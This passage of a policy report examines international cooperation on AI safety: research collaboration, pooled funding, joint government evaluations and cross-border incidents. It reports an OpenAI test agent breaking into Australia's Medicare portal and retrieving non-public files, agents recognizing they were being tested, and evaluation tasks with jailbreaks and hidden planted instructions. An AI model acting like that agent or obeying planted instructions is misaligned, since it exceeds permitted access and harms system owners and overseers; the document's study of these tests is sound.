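Gallo and colleagues found that Britain and Germany had moved closer to the United States and away from China, while Canada, France, Israel, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands had moved closer to both. Four of those six, Canada, France, Japan and the Netherlands, signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security in November 2026. They would be well placed to pass research between the United States and China.

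Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI papers and describe 2017 to 2021 as the peak of international collaboration, followed by a "strategic bifurcation" from 2022 to 2025. The safety data that Bucknall and colleagues used cover only 2022 from that later period, so we can't tell from their figure whether safety research followed the rest of AI or held up better.

*US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, a study of 74 technologies by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, found that collaboration between the two countries peaked earlier, in 2019. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and in slightly more than a quarter by the time of the study, though the United States was still China's largest partner.

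ASPI also adjusts for the growth of research by dividing joint work by the geometric average of the two countries' output (the square root of the product of their totals). By this measure, the relationship is drifting back to its 2005 level. But the adjusted figure can fall even when joint work increases. If two countries each publish 100 papers and write 10 together, the ratio is 10 / 100, or 0.10. If one of them grows to 400 papers and they write 15 together, the ratio is 15 / 200, or 0.075.

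The growth of China's research output explains much of the general fall in the share of its papers with foreign co-authors. Between 2018 and 2022, that share fell in all 20 fields that *The Securitization of Science* (2026) examined. It fell by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. If governments had mainly frightened researchers away from sensitive technology, we would expect a larger fall in engineering than in psychology. Scientific American's figures for all the sciences also fit the growth explanation. About 110,000 Chinese papers had foreign co-authors in 2018, or 26.6% of the total. The share had dropped by 7.2% by 2023, but China's output had almost doubled to 759,000 papers, so the number with foreign co-authors must have risen to at least 147,000.

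American and Chinese scientists wrote fewer papers together in ASPI's 74 technologies even before any adjustment, so growth in domestic research does not explain the decline. Government policy is a more likely cause. For AI, the evidence supports only the conclusion that joint papers have grown more slowly than the field.

### An American laboratory in Beijing

Co-authorship data can miss some of the most important joint work. One example is the residual network, the method behind the 2015 deep learning advance that Bucknall and colleagues describe. Kaiming He and three colleagues invented it at Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft opened in China in 1998.

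A neural network consists of layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's output. More layers should let a network recognize more complicated patterns, but researchers had found that very deep networks were hard to train and made more mistakes, even on their training images. He's team added shortcuts that carry the input of a few layers around them and add it to their output. Those layers then only have to learn what to change. If no change would help, they can learn to add almost nothing, so extra layers do much less harm.

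The team trained a network with 152 layers, when the previous year's best networks had about 20. They published the method, and developers worldwide adopted it. Large language models still use this kind of shortcut.

All four inventors listed Microsoft Research as their institution, so a count of joint papers would probably assign their work to a single country. ETO would also not count it as safety research, because it improved AI performance in general. The safety data would therefore omit one of the most influential results of American and Chinese cooperation in AI.

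A joint safety laboratory might not do the same as Microsoft, which wanted to improve AI and had no reason to hold such a result back. But its staff would need similar skills and would study how models learn. The founding governments would have to decide beforehand what to do when somebody finds a better way to train a model. Publishing the method would give everybody more powerful AI, while keeping it secret would still leave it with all the partners, including any rival among them.

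### What researchers have to check

Suppose a computer scientist in California wants to write a paper with a colleague in Beijing on detecting when a model is lying. Besides the usual checks on her partner, she has to consider whether anyone could misuse the results. If she plans to send him software, she should consult the Commerce Control List, the US government's list of items subject to export controls, which includes some encryption software. If a Chinese company wanted to invest in her laboratory's start-up, a US government committee called CFIUS might review the deal for its effect on national security.

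From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department's China Initiative investigated economic espionage. According to ASPI, it mainly prosecuted academics who had not properly disclosed Chinese ties when they applied for federal grants. A scientist who remembers those cases might well choose a Canadian partner over a Chinese one, even for a project that would break no rule.

Governments have also withdrawn money. Spending by Britain's national research funder on joint projects with China fell from £112 million in 2016 to £400,000 in 2022. Australia's main grants body cut its funding for projects with collaborators in China from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024. The Biden administration narrowed the US–China science agreement and removed provisions that encouraged ties beyond government channels. The British and Australian figures cover all sciences, and safety research would have been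 a tiny part of them.

Export controls on computer chips affect joint research less directly. The United States introduced controls on AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them in October 2023 and December 2024 (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). Chinese and American researchers can still write papers together under these controls, but a scientist in Beijing may lack the chips to repeat an experiment that a partner ran in California.

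Sanctions can also make countries more secretive. Chinese announcements of new supercomputers frequently led to American sanctions in the late 2010s and early 2020s, and in 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that China now releases less information, probably because of the sanctions. Shared risk management depends on countries disclosing what they have built, so sanctions that punish disclosure make it harder, even if they are justified on other grounds.

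### Pooled money

The clearest example of countries funding AI safety research together is the Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025. It supports alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The project offers grants of up to £1 million, access to computing power and advice from AISI's scientists. Private funders can also invest in companies working on alignment. DIGIT reported at the launch that up to £5 million would be available in cloud computing credits.

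The project receives public money from three countries, through British bodies and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Microsoft also contribute, along with several philanthropic and private funds. The project started with just over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that. Neither the US government nor any Chinese organization is among the listed backers.

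More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 based on criteria including relevance, feasibility, originality and team strength, and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then judged the full proposals, and 60 won grants. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* says the grants are spread over eight countries but does not name the countries.

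AISI has described some grantees' plans but has not yet announced results. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, so it is important that others judge the proposals. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control.

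A group at Stanford is working on a more predictable way to train models, which could make it easier to steer them toward safe behavior. The group will also test whether a change to the design speeds up training and improves performance. Even research paid for by a fund devoted to alignment could therefore help any developer build more capable models.

The AI Safety Fund is older, smaller and mostly private. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created it in October 2023 with several philanthropic partners. The four companies also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that now manages the fund.

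| | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Over £27 million | Over $10 million |
| Government money | British, Canadian and Australian | None listed |
| Manager | A British government institute | An industry body |
| Latest awards | 60 projects, February 2026 | 11 grantees, December 2025 |
| Applications | Over 800 | Over 100 |

In its December 2025 round, the AI Safety Fund gave more than $5 million for work such as monitoring AI agents for signs of scheming and testing whether models could help with biological attacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the University of Toronto, the British company Faculty AI and several American universities among the recipients. This funding crosses borders without any agreement between governments.

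The AI Safety Fund's management has become less independent. The Meridian Institute, an outside organization, ran the fund until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the companies whose models need testing, then took over and now chooses who gets paid to test them. In its first round, the fund supported only research on models already in use, so grantees could not look for dangers before a release.

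A government can fund foreign researchers without a partner government. AISI's Challenge Fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project to experts around the world. This is close to the case in economic theory where one country buys a public good because it is worth the price to that country alone. Funding research this way avoids negotiations over who pays, but the amount is limited to what British taxpayers will support.

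The EU pools far more public research money through its common budget, though most of it is not for AI safety. A common budget also doesn't guarantee close ties. Gallo and colleagues found that up to 2021, the EU's most productive countries worked unusually closely on AI with smaller neighbors, but not with each other.

All these safety funds are tiny compared with spending on AI itself. The Alignment Project has £27 million, or roughly $36 million. Private investors put about 8,000 times as much, $285.9 billion, into American AI in 2025, according to the Stanford index.

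The comparison makes safety spending look smaller than it is, because companies do their own safety research, governments fund it separately, and much of the $285.9 billion pays for buildings, chips and sales staff. Still, the project could have quadrupled its grants for about $108 million more, which three wealthy governments could easily afford. The number of applications suggests that a shortage of willing researchers was not the main obstacle, although some of the rejected proposals were presumably weak.

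It is also unclear how long the funding will last. The British government announced in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said that a similar program was "unlikely" in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers need more certainty to hire staff for several years.

### Would the work have happened anyway?

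AlShebli, Memon and colleagues found in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* that joint papers have more impact. This does not prove that collaboration improved the research. Strong researchers find foreign partners more easily, so their papers might have done well anyway. A joint paper may also have more impact because its authors have colleagues in both countries who are likely to notice it.

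Comparing each researcher's joint papers with their other papers would remove some of this difference, but not all of it, because people may save their best ideas for their best partners. A frequently cited paper also has not necessarily made any AI system safer. ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. This shows that researchers read safety work, but citations do not measure whether developers use it.

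The same problem applies to grants. LawZero was already working on its system when it won money from the Alignment Project, and it might have funded the work another way. So we can't tell from a list of 60 funded projects how much extra research the pooled money paid for.

AISI could find out more by following the 41 shortlisted proposals that did not get a grant. If most of those teams soon do the same work with money from elsewhere, the fund added less research than it paid for. If most drop the work, the pooled fund probably paid for research that nobody else would have funded. The comparison would be imperfect because reviewers presumably rejected the weaker proposals, but the teams that narrowly missed a grant should be fairly similar to those that narrowly won one.

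## Joint tests of AI models by governments

Member governments of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have run three joint tests of AI models since 2024 and published detailed accounts of their methods, including their mistakes. These tests are the nearest thing to an experiment on collaboration, though no country did the same work alone for comparison.

### The Network and its new name

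The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The United States was the first chair and hosted the opening meeting in November 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. Members meet every few months, usually alongside a summit or a research conference, and take turns leading projects. Their publications are not binding on developers.

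The group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. It changed its name after a meeting in San Diego, when Britain also took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains the change as a new focus on the science of measurement, which has to keep up with the technology. The US government emphasizes different aims. It takes part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) from NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute.

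Both governments had already removed the word "safety" from the names of their own institutes, though neither said that it wanted to get rid of the word. The British institute is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The narrower focus probably makes it easier for the members to stay together, because governments that want to restrict AI and governments that want to sell it both need to know what a model can do.

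### American and British tests in 2024

The American and British institutes worked together before the Network had finished its first test. In November 2024 they published results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release for biological, cyber and software abilities and for safety. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes these as "separate but complementary tests", so the work was partly coordination and partly collaboration. The institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 that year.

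In *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, Hersey (2024) called the Claude test and the Network's pilot the first real signs of collaboration, but asked whether it would last, since the American institute's future was uncertain and Britain seemed reluctant to make developers hand over their models.

### Three joint exercises

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
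|---|---|---|---|
| Listed participants | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Every member except the United States | Every member except the United States |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Four unnamed models in the main tests |
| Languages | 14 in one benchmark | 10 | 9 for fraud and data leaks |
| Size | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 fraud and leak tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks |
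| Runs | Separate runs by three institutes | One per model and language for the main results | One for fraud and leaks; ten attempts per hacking task |

For the pilot, the three institutes tested the same Meta model. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; SQuAD2.0, which asks questions about a passage of text; and MMMLU, which tests general knowledge in 14 languages. Their experts met every week and recorded their choices. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to show differences between strong models, but it wanted to learn about the process of testing together.

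Having three teams give one model the same questions was a sensible way to begin, because any gap between their scores had to come from chance or from how each team ran the test. The main lesson was that minor differences in method can affect the results, according to TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*.

### Testing safeguards in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). They wanted to know whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in other languages, and whether another AI model can grade the answers.

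*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) is the full report. The testers started with 699 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). They translated these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, which produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, though some languages got only part of the set. Singapore ran the prompts through both models. A third model and people who knew the language each graded every answer, and the human grade counted when the two grades differed.

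On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Vij and colleagues don't say which model got which score. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but the results stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, where only about half of at least one model's answers were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

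English was not always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other. These scores come from a single run of at most 148 privacy prompts per language, so some of the gap may be chance. However, the testers also repeated the whole test three times in English and twice in Japanese, and judged the results consistent enough.

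The automated grader's verdicts differed from those of human graders on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin answers. In four of the ten languages, the rate was 5% or less. In one Japanese-themed prompt, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and wanted to run a DNA test on it. The model explained what the test would require and advised consulting a lawyer. The automated grader accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning. The human grader rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the user to go ahead. This was the most common kind of disagreement, and a government that relied on the automated grader would think such a model was safer than people judged it to be.

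### Testing agents for fraud and leaks

The third exercise tested AI agents equipped with tools such as email and web browsers. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both parts of the work.

The fraud and leak tasks came in three forms.

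- A user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passes if it refuses.
- A user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page that the agent opens contains a hidden instruction, for instance to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if the hidden instruction fails.
- A user asks for something that the agent could do carelessly, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves out the password or asks what to do.

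Two models acted as agents in English and eight other languages, using only simulated tools, and were graded by two other models and by people. The larger agent passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and averaged about 46%. The smaller one passed between 14% and 35% and averaged about 23%. The results showed no consistent pattern across languages.

Not all of the failures behind these numbers were dangerous. Agents also failed when they refused a harmless request or could not work their tools. In English, they failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The pass rates therefore mix safety with competence, and a more capable agent could score better without being any more careful. Seah and colleagues recommend reporting each type of task separately, which would help distinguish the two.

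Automated graders did worse in this test than in the language test. Depending on the language, one disagreed with people on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other on 23 to 41%. In one task, a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the automated graders classified the request as harmless.

The choice of grader can change a score substantially. Suppose human graders pass an agent on 46 of 100 tasks and an automated grader disagrees with them on 23, wrongly passing 18 and wrongly failing five. The automated pass rate will be 59% (46 + 18 − 5). The automated graders in this exercise were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin they were stricter than the human graders.

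Some agents also recognized that they were in a simulation. One completed a task to invent a false identity and apply for an American Social Security number, then advised the user to use such simulations responsibly. The testers noticed at least seven cases like this in English. So joint tests also face the problem Bengio and colleagues describe, of models recognizing tests.

### Testing agents for hacking

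Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two other models on puzzles in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text by breaking a code or exploiting a weakness in a computer system. They used 79 puzzles from a benchmark called Intercode and 40 harder ones from Cybench. With one standard setup, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on Intercode and Model F in 56.5%, but their success rates on Cybench were only 10.5% and 8.2%. The choice of benchmark affected the scores more than anything else the testers examined.

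The institutes then changed one part of the setup at a time. Neither changing the instructions nor removing a tool had a significant effect overall. When they removed the tool for running Python programs, for example, the agents ran Python from the command line instead. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) to 5 million, produced almost no extra successes. Model E tended to repeat itself until it reached the limit, while Model F often gave up early.

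#### How temperature changed the score

Temperature was the exception. A model writes one token at a time, picking each from a list of candidates that each have a probability. To apply a temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A higher temperature makes the model more likely to pick unlikely candidates.

Suppose an agent choosing between a good step and a bad one has a 10% chance of taking the bad one at a temperature of 1. At 0.55, the lowest temperature in the exercise, that chance falls to about 2%. At 1.15, the highest, it rises to about 13%. Over 20 such choices, the agent has a 69% chance of avoiding every bad step at the low temperature but only a 6% chance at the high one. Real agents can recover from a bad step, so their scores should fall much less.

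Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between those two temperatures, although it tried more than twice as many different commands. Model F was hardly affected. Seah and colleagues think this was because Model F's other settings already excluded the least likely tokens.

Two institutes could therefore give Model E the same puzzles, report very different scores and both be right. Agreeing on one temperature for every model wouldn't fully solve the problem, since the same temperature affected these two models differently. The sources also disagree about which model became less accurate as the temperature rose. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* says it was Model F, while Seah and colleagues say it was Model E.

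#### Scoring and broken puzzles

Results also depend on how testers count successes. Each agent attempted each puzzle ten times. If an agent solved a puzzle three times, a tester who reports the average would score it 30%, while a tester who checks whether any attempt worked would count the puzzle as solved. Model F had a mix of successes and failures on 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles, and Model E on 39. The average may be the wrong measure for a security agency, because a criminal can usually try again.

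Some of the puzzles were faulty. The agent's instructions for one referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A search for error messages found signs of technical faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Agents could often have worked around these faults, so the faults do not explain all those failures, but they probably made both models look weaker than they were. Underestimating a model is a worse error than overestimating it when the purpose is to find out whether the model is dangerous.

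### What the institutes learned about working together

The results are weak evidence about AI in late 2026, because the models are old and the samples were small. With 156 tasks per language, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. The institutes said from the start that they cared more about methods than scores, and the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) stresses that the aim was not to rank models.

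The partners got better at working together. During the language test, they added a "not applicable" label for unusual answers that the existing labels did not fit well. They used one automated grader in that test and two in the later agent test, where they also kept the automated grades off the human graders' main sheet so that people would not simply copy them. These improvements are modest, but fixing their own mistakes within five months is a sign that the partnership is working reasonably well.

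Testers from different countries also spotted problems that a single team might have missed. One prompt was about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian testers who handled Cantonese pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada, so the request was legal there. French testers noticed that the automated graders had to work out the type of each task, even though the testers already knew it, so the French team wrote simpler instructions.

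Translation caused more trouble than the partners expected. An agent's task and its tools have to match, so a translator who changes a person's name in the task must also change it in the tool. When someone forgot, the tool could fail and cause the agent to fail too. Graders also disagreed about what counts as harm, such as whether unblocking a website is always unsafe, or whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Countries with different privacy laws could reasonably answer such questions differently, and more testing will not settle these questions.

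These tests may not have needed several governments. The Network tested models in Mandarin, Farsi and Telugu without China, Iran or India taking part, so one well-funded institute could presumably have hired the speakers. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists five outside research groups that helped with Australia's share of the testing. The stronger argument for joint tests is that each government is more likely to trust a method its own staff have used.

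Singapore also ran most of the language, fraud and leak tests on its own computers and sent the answers to its partners for grading. This was efficient, but for most languages nobody checked whether another institute would get the same answers. Australia and Japan did rerun the language test in Mandarin and Japanese, and the pilot was designed around this kind of check.

The partners were on friendly terms and mostly used public questions and models that anyone can download, so the exercises don't test the view of Bucknall and colleagues that evaluations are harder for rivals to share than verification or protocols. The United States did not take part in the two larger exercises, although the hacking tests used an American version of Cybench.

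### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the Network published guidance that its members had agreed on, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Under this guidance, testers should decide what they want to find out before they begin. They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, check their results for faults, say how uncertain the results are, and describe each evaluation separately. The setup should match the purpose, since testing what a model could do at its best requires a different setup from testing how it performs in ordinary use. Testers should also consider different languages and cultures, and write headline findings that non-specialists can understand.

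Few testers would object to any of this. The questions that members left open are more revealing.

- Should every test start from a theory of how the ability in question could lead to harm?
- What should a tester with little time and money do first?
- Which methods and results should testers share, and which should they keep private?
- How closely should testers have to follow a standard report form?
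- How should they test a complete product instead of only the model inside it?

How much test material to share is the hardest question for a group that exists to pool knowledge. A public test lets other countries check a result, but developers may train their models on the questions, which raises scores without improving the models. In October 2026 the American institute and the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that it was important to keep the data away from models so that the results could be trusted. Each additional partner who sees such questions makes a leak more likely. Canada's institute favors openness about methods but would withhold sensitive material, such as data on weapons and ways around safeguards, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

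At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the Network (abbreviated NAAIMES under its new name) presented its first full guidance document rather than a fourth joint test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) is mainly for independent testers who use existing benchmarks. One of its most useful recommendations is to divide the questions before starting. With 100 questions, a tester might look closely at three, use 72 to find the instructions that work best, and keep 25 for the final score. Without this division, a tester who tries 20 sets of instructions on the same questions and reports the best result will get a score that is partly due to luck.

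The guidance also tells testers to compare automated grades with human ones on a representative sample, run each question several times, and keep full records. The Network's own tests fall short of this standard, since the main language and fraud results came from single runs. The members seem to have learned from those tests, which is a good sign for the guidance.

But the guidance covers only the easiest part of the subject. It leaves out agents, red-teaming, uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. A government would most need these before deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Members plan to work on agents next.

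The United States has strongly influenced this work, although it no longer coordinates the Network. The guidance builds mainly on a NIST document, and NIST says that the February consensus reflects many of the American institute's efforts. Smaller members get good methods at little cost, and the United States gains partners who test AI the way it prefers.

### The dispute over British access

A shared method for testing models before release is of little use if the tester can't get the models. Britain has no major AI developer, and its institute gets unreleased models through voluntary agreements with companies, most of them American. In September 2026 it became clear that this arrangement could easily change.

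Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

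On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. According to Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). The administration official said Washington wanted to make American systems secure before partners received the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

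It is not certain that the request explains why AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1. Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report. At the model's launch, the company said it was coordinating with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. This statement is consistent with the official's account but does not show who made the decision or when.

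The White House's argument was reasonable, because if a new model can find weaknesses in American computer systems, the government will want to repair them before anyone else, including an ally, gets the model. The request was for a delay rather than a ban, but a delay that lasts until the release date still prevents an ally from testing the model before release, and a second team may notice something the American testers missed.

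In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and was working with the US government and major developers. The Indian Express reports that the announcement did not name all the models, so it is unclear from the announcement whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Narayan was confident about access but said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

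Most other members of the Network would be in a weaker position than Britain, which has the best-funded institute of its kind and long-standing ties with the companies. A British law requiring developers to submit their models could keep an untested model off the British market, but it couldn't make an American company disobey its own government. An agreement between the two governments could do more, for example by setting a deadline for the American review so that British testers still have time to test the model before its release.

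### Have joint tests changed a release decision?

No joint test is publicly known to have delayed, changed or stopped the release of a model. The Network's pilot and language test could not have affected the original releases, because the models were already available. Vij and colleagues offer advice for later models, such as training and testing them on material written in each language instead of relying on English, but developers do not have to follow it.

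The American and British tests of 2024 had a better chance of leading to changes in the model, since they took place before release. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October of that year. The institutes published their results in November, but they might have told the company about a problem before the release. A developer has little reason to publicize a danger that it found and fixed, so the lack of a public example of such a change is only weak evidence that the tests had no effect.

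In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute explains that evaluations can inform a cycle of tests, repairs and further tests before the developer decides whether to release a model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it was "very difficult" to establish what test results mean outside the test. A company that wants to go ahead with a release can cite that uncertainty.

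American companies promised in September 2026 to work with an independent outside evaluator. An American evaluator working alone would satisfy this, so the promise does not by itself create a role for joint tests by governments.

The institutes could make their influence easier to judge by publishing a short record after each release. It would give the date they received the model, the problems they reported, what the developer changed, and whether a second test confirmed the fix. They could leave out technical details of anything dangerous. If two institutes had tested the model, the record could also state which found each problem, so readers could see how often the second team caught something the first had missed.

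## AI incidents that crossed borders

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website, and nobody in Australia knew for almost three months. It could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The argument for pooling AI safety work assumes that some serious AI risks cross borders and that no country can manage them alone. This case tests both premises because OpenAI is an American company.

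### The Medicare breach

In an internal test, OpenAI asked an AI agent to find information about public medical spending, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files.

The harm was small. The portal holds no private or financial data about individuals, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, but the agent did see internal file names and non-public statistics. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had to investigate and take the portal offline. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected. By comparison, a 2022 breach at the Australian health insurer Medibank exposed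 data on about 9.7 million people.

On 23 November a minister gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* has a timeline based on them. Its main steps are below, in Australian time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal. |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of past runs. |
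| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox that takes cybersecurity tips from the public. |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline. |
| 17 September | The agency briefs the responsible minister's advisers. |
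| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear about the breach. |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the breach on 24 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the breach to the email, starting from 18 June, the US date of the breach. Counting from the Australian date gives 83 days.

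For up to 54 of those 83 days, OpenAI did not know about the incident, and for at least 29 it knew but had not told Australia. The news took another nine days to get from the inbox to the prime minister's office. ITPro reports that OpenAI attributed its part of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

OpenAI had an earlier chance to tell the Australian government in person. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had known about the incident for about three weeks by then, though Altman may not have.

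### Where a reporting duty would have helped

Imagine a rule that a developer must tell a named office in the affected country within 72 hours of recording a breach.

The rule would have made no difference during the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. Better monitoring of OpenAI's agents might have helped, as might better monitoring in Australia. Albanese said investigators would look at why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

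The rule would have mattered most over the next 29 days. OpenAI would have had to send its notice by about 15 August. If Services Australia had then taken the same four days to confirm the flaw and shut the portal, it would have done so around 19 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. Anyone else who found the flaw in those four weeks could have used it. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said attackers now take about 10 hours to exploit a newly detected weakness, down from about two and a half years.

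A named office would also have shortened the last nine days. Tom's Hardware reports that Katy Gallagher, the minister for the public service, admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. According to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said incident reports have to be timely, complete and sent to the right address, and that OpenAI's was not. His criticism is fair, but if Australia had no dedicated address for AI incidents, OpenAI couldn't have used one.

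So a reporting duty would not have prevented the breach. It would have cut the time that a known hole stayed open.

It would also have to apply to governments. Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, but most other countries presumably learned of the breach when Albanese spoke nine days later. In between, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Such a request is understandable while engineers are repairing a system, but a foreign health ministry with a similar portal would have wanted to know about the flaw.

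One answer is to set two deadlines, a short one for telling the victim privately and a longer one for telling everyone else. OpenAI published its own reporting framework on 16 September, which puts incidents that affect a third party on a "Slow Track". An unfixed flaw is a good reason to delay publication, but it doesn't justify telling the victim late.

Reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records. If every breach a company finds leads to a fine, the company has a reason to search less carefully. Australia plans to give some protection from penalties to companies that report on time, which helps with incidents they already know about. It would probably also need a minimum standard for monitoring to make companies look for the others.

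### Could Australia do this alone?

Albanese announced on 10 November that his government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. Australia will create an AI safety regulator and require developers to meet safety standards. The review recommended compulsory reporting of incidents within a fixed time. Officials will consider making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI model from causing harm. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences.

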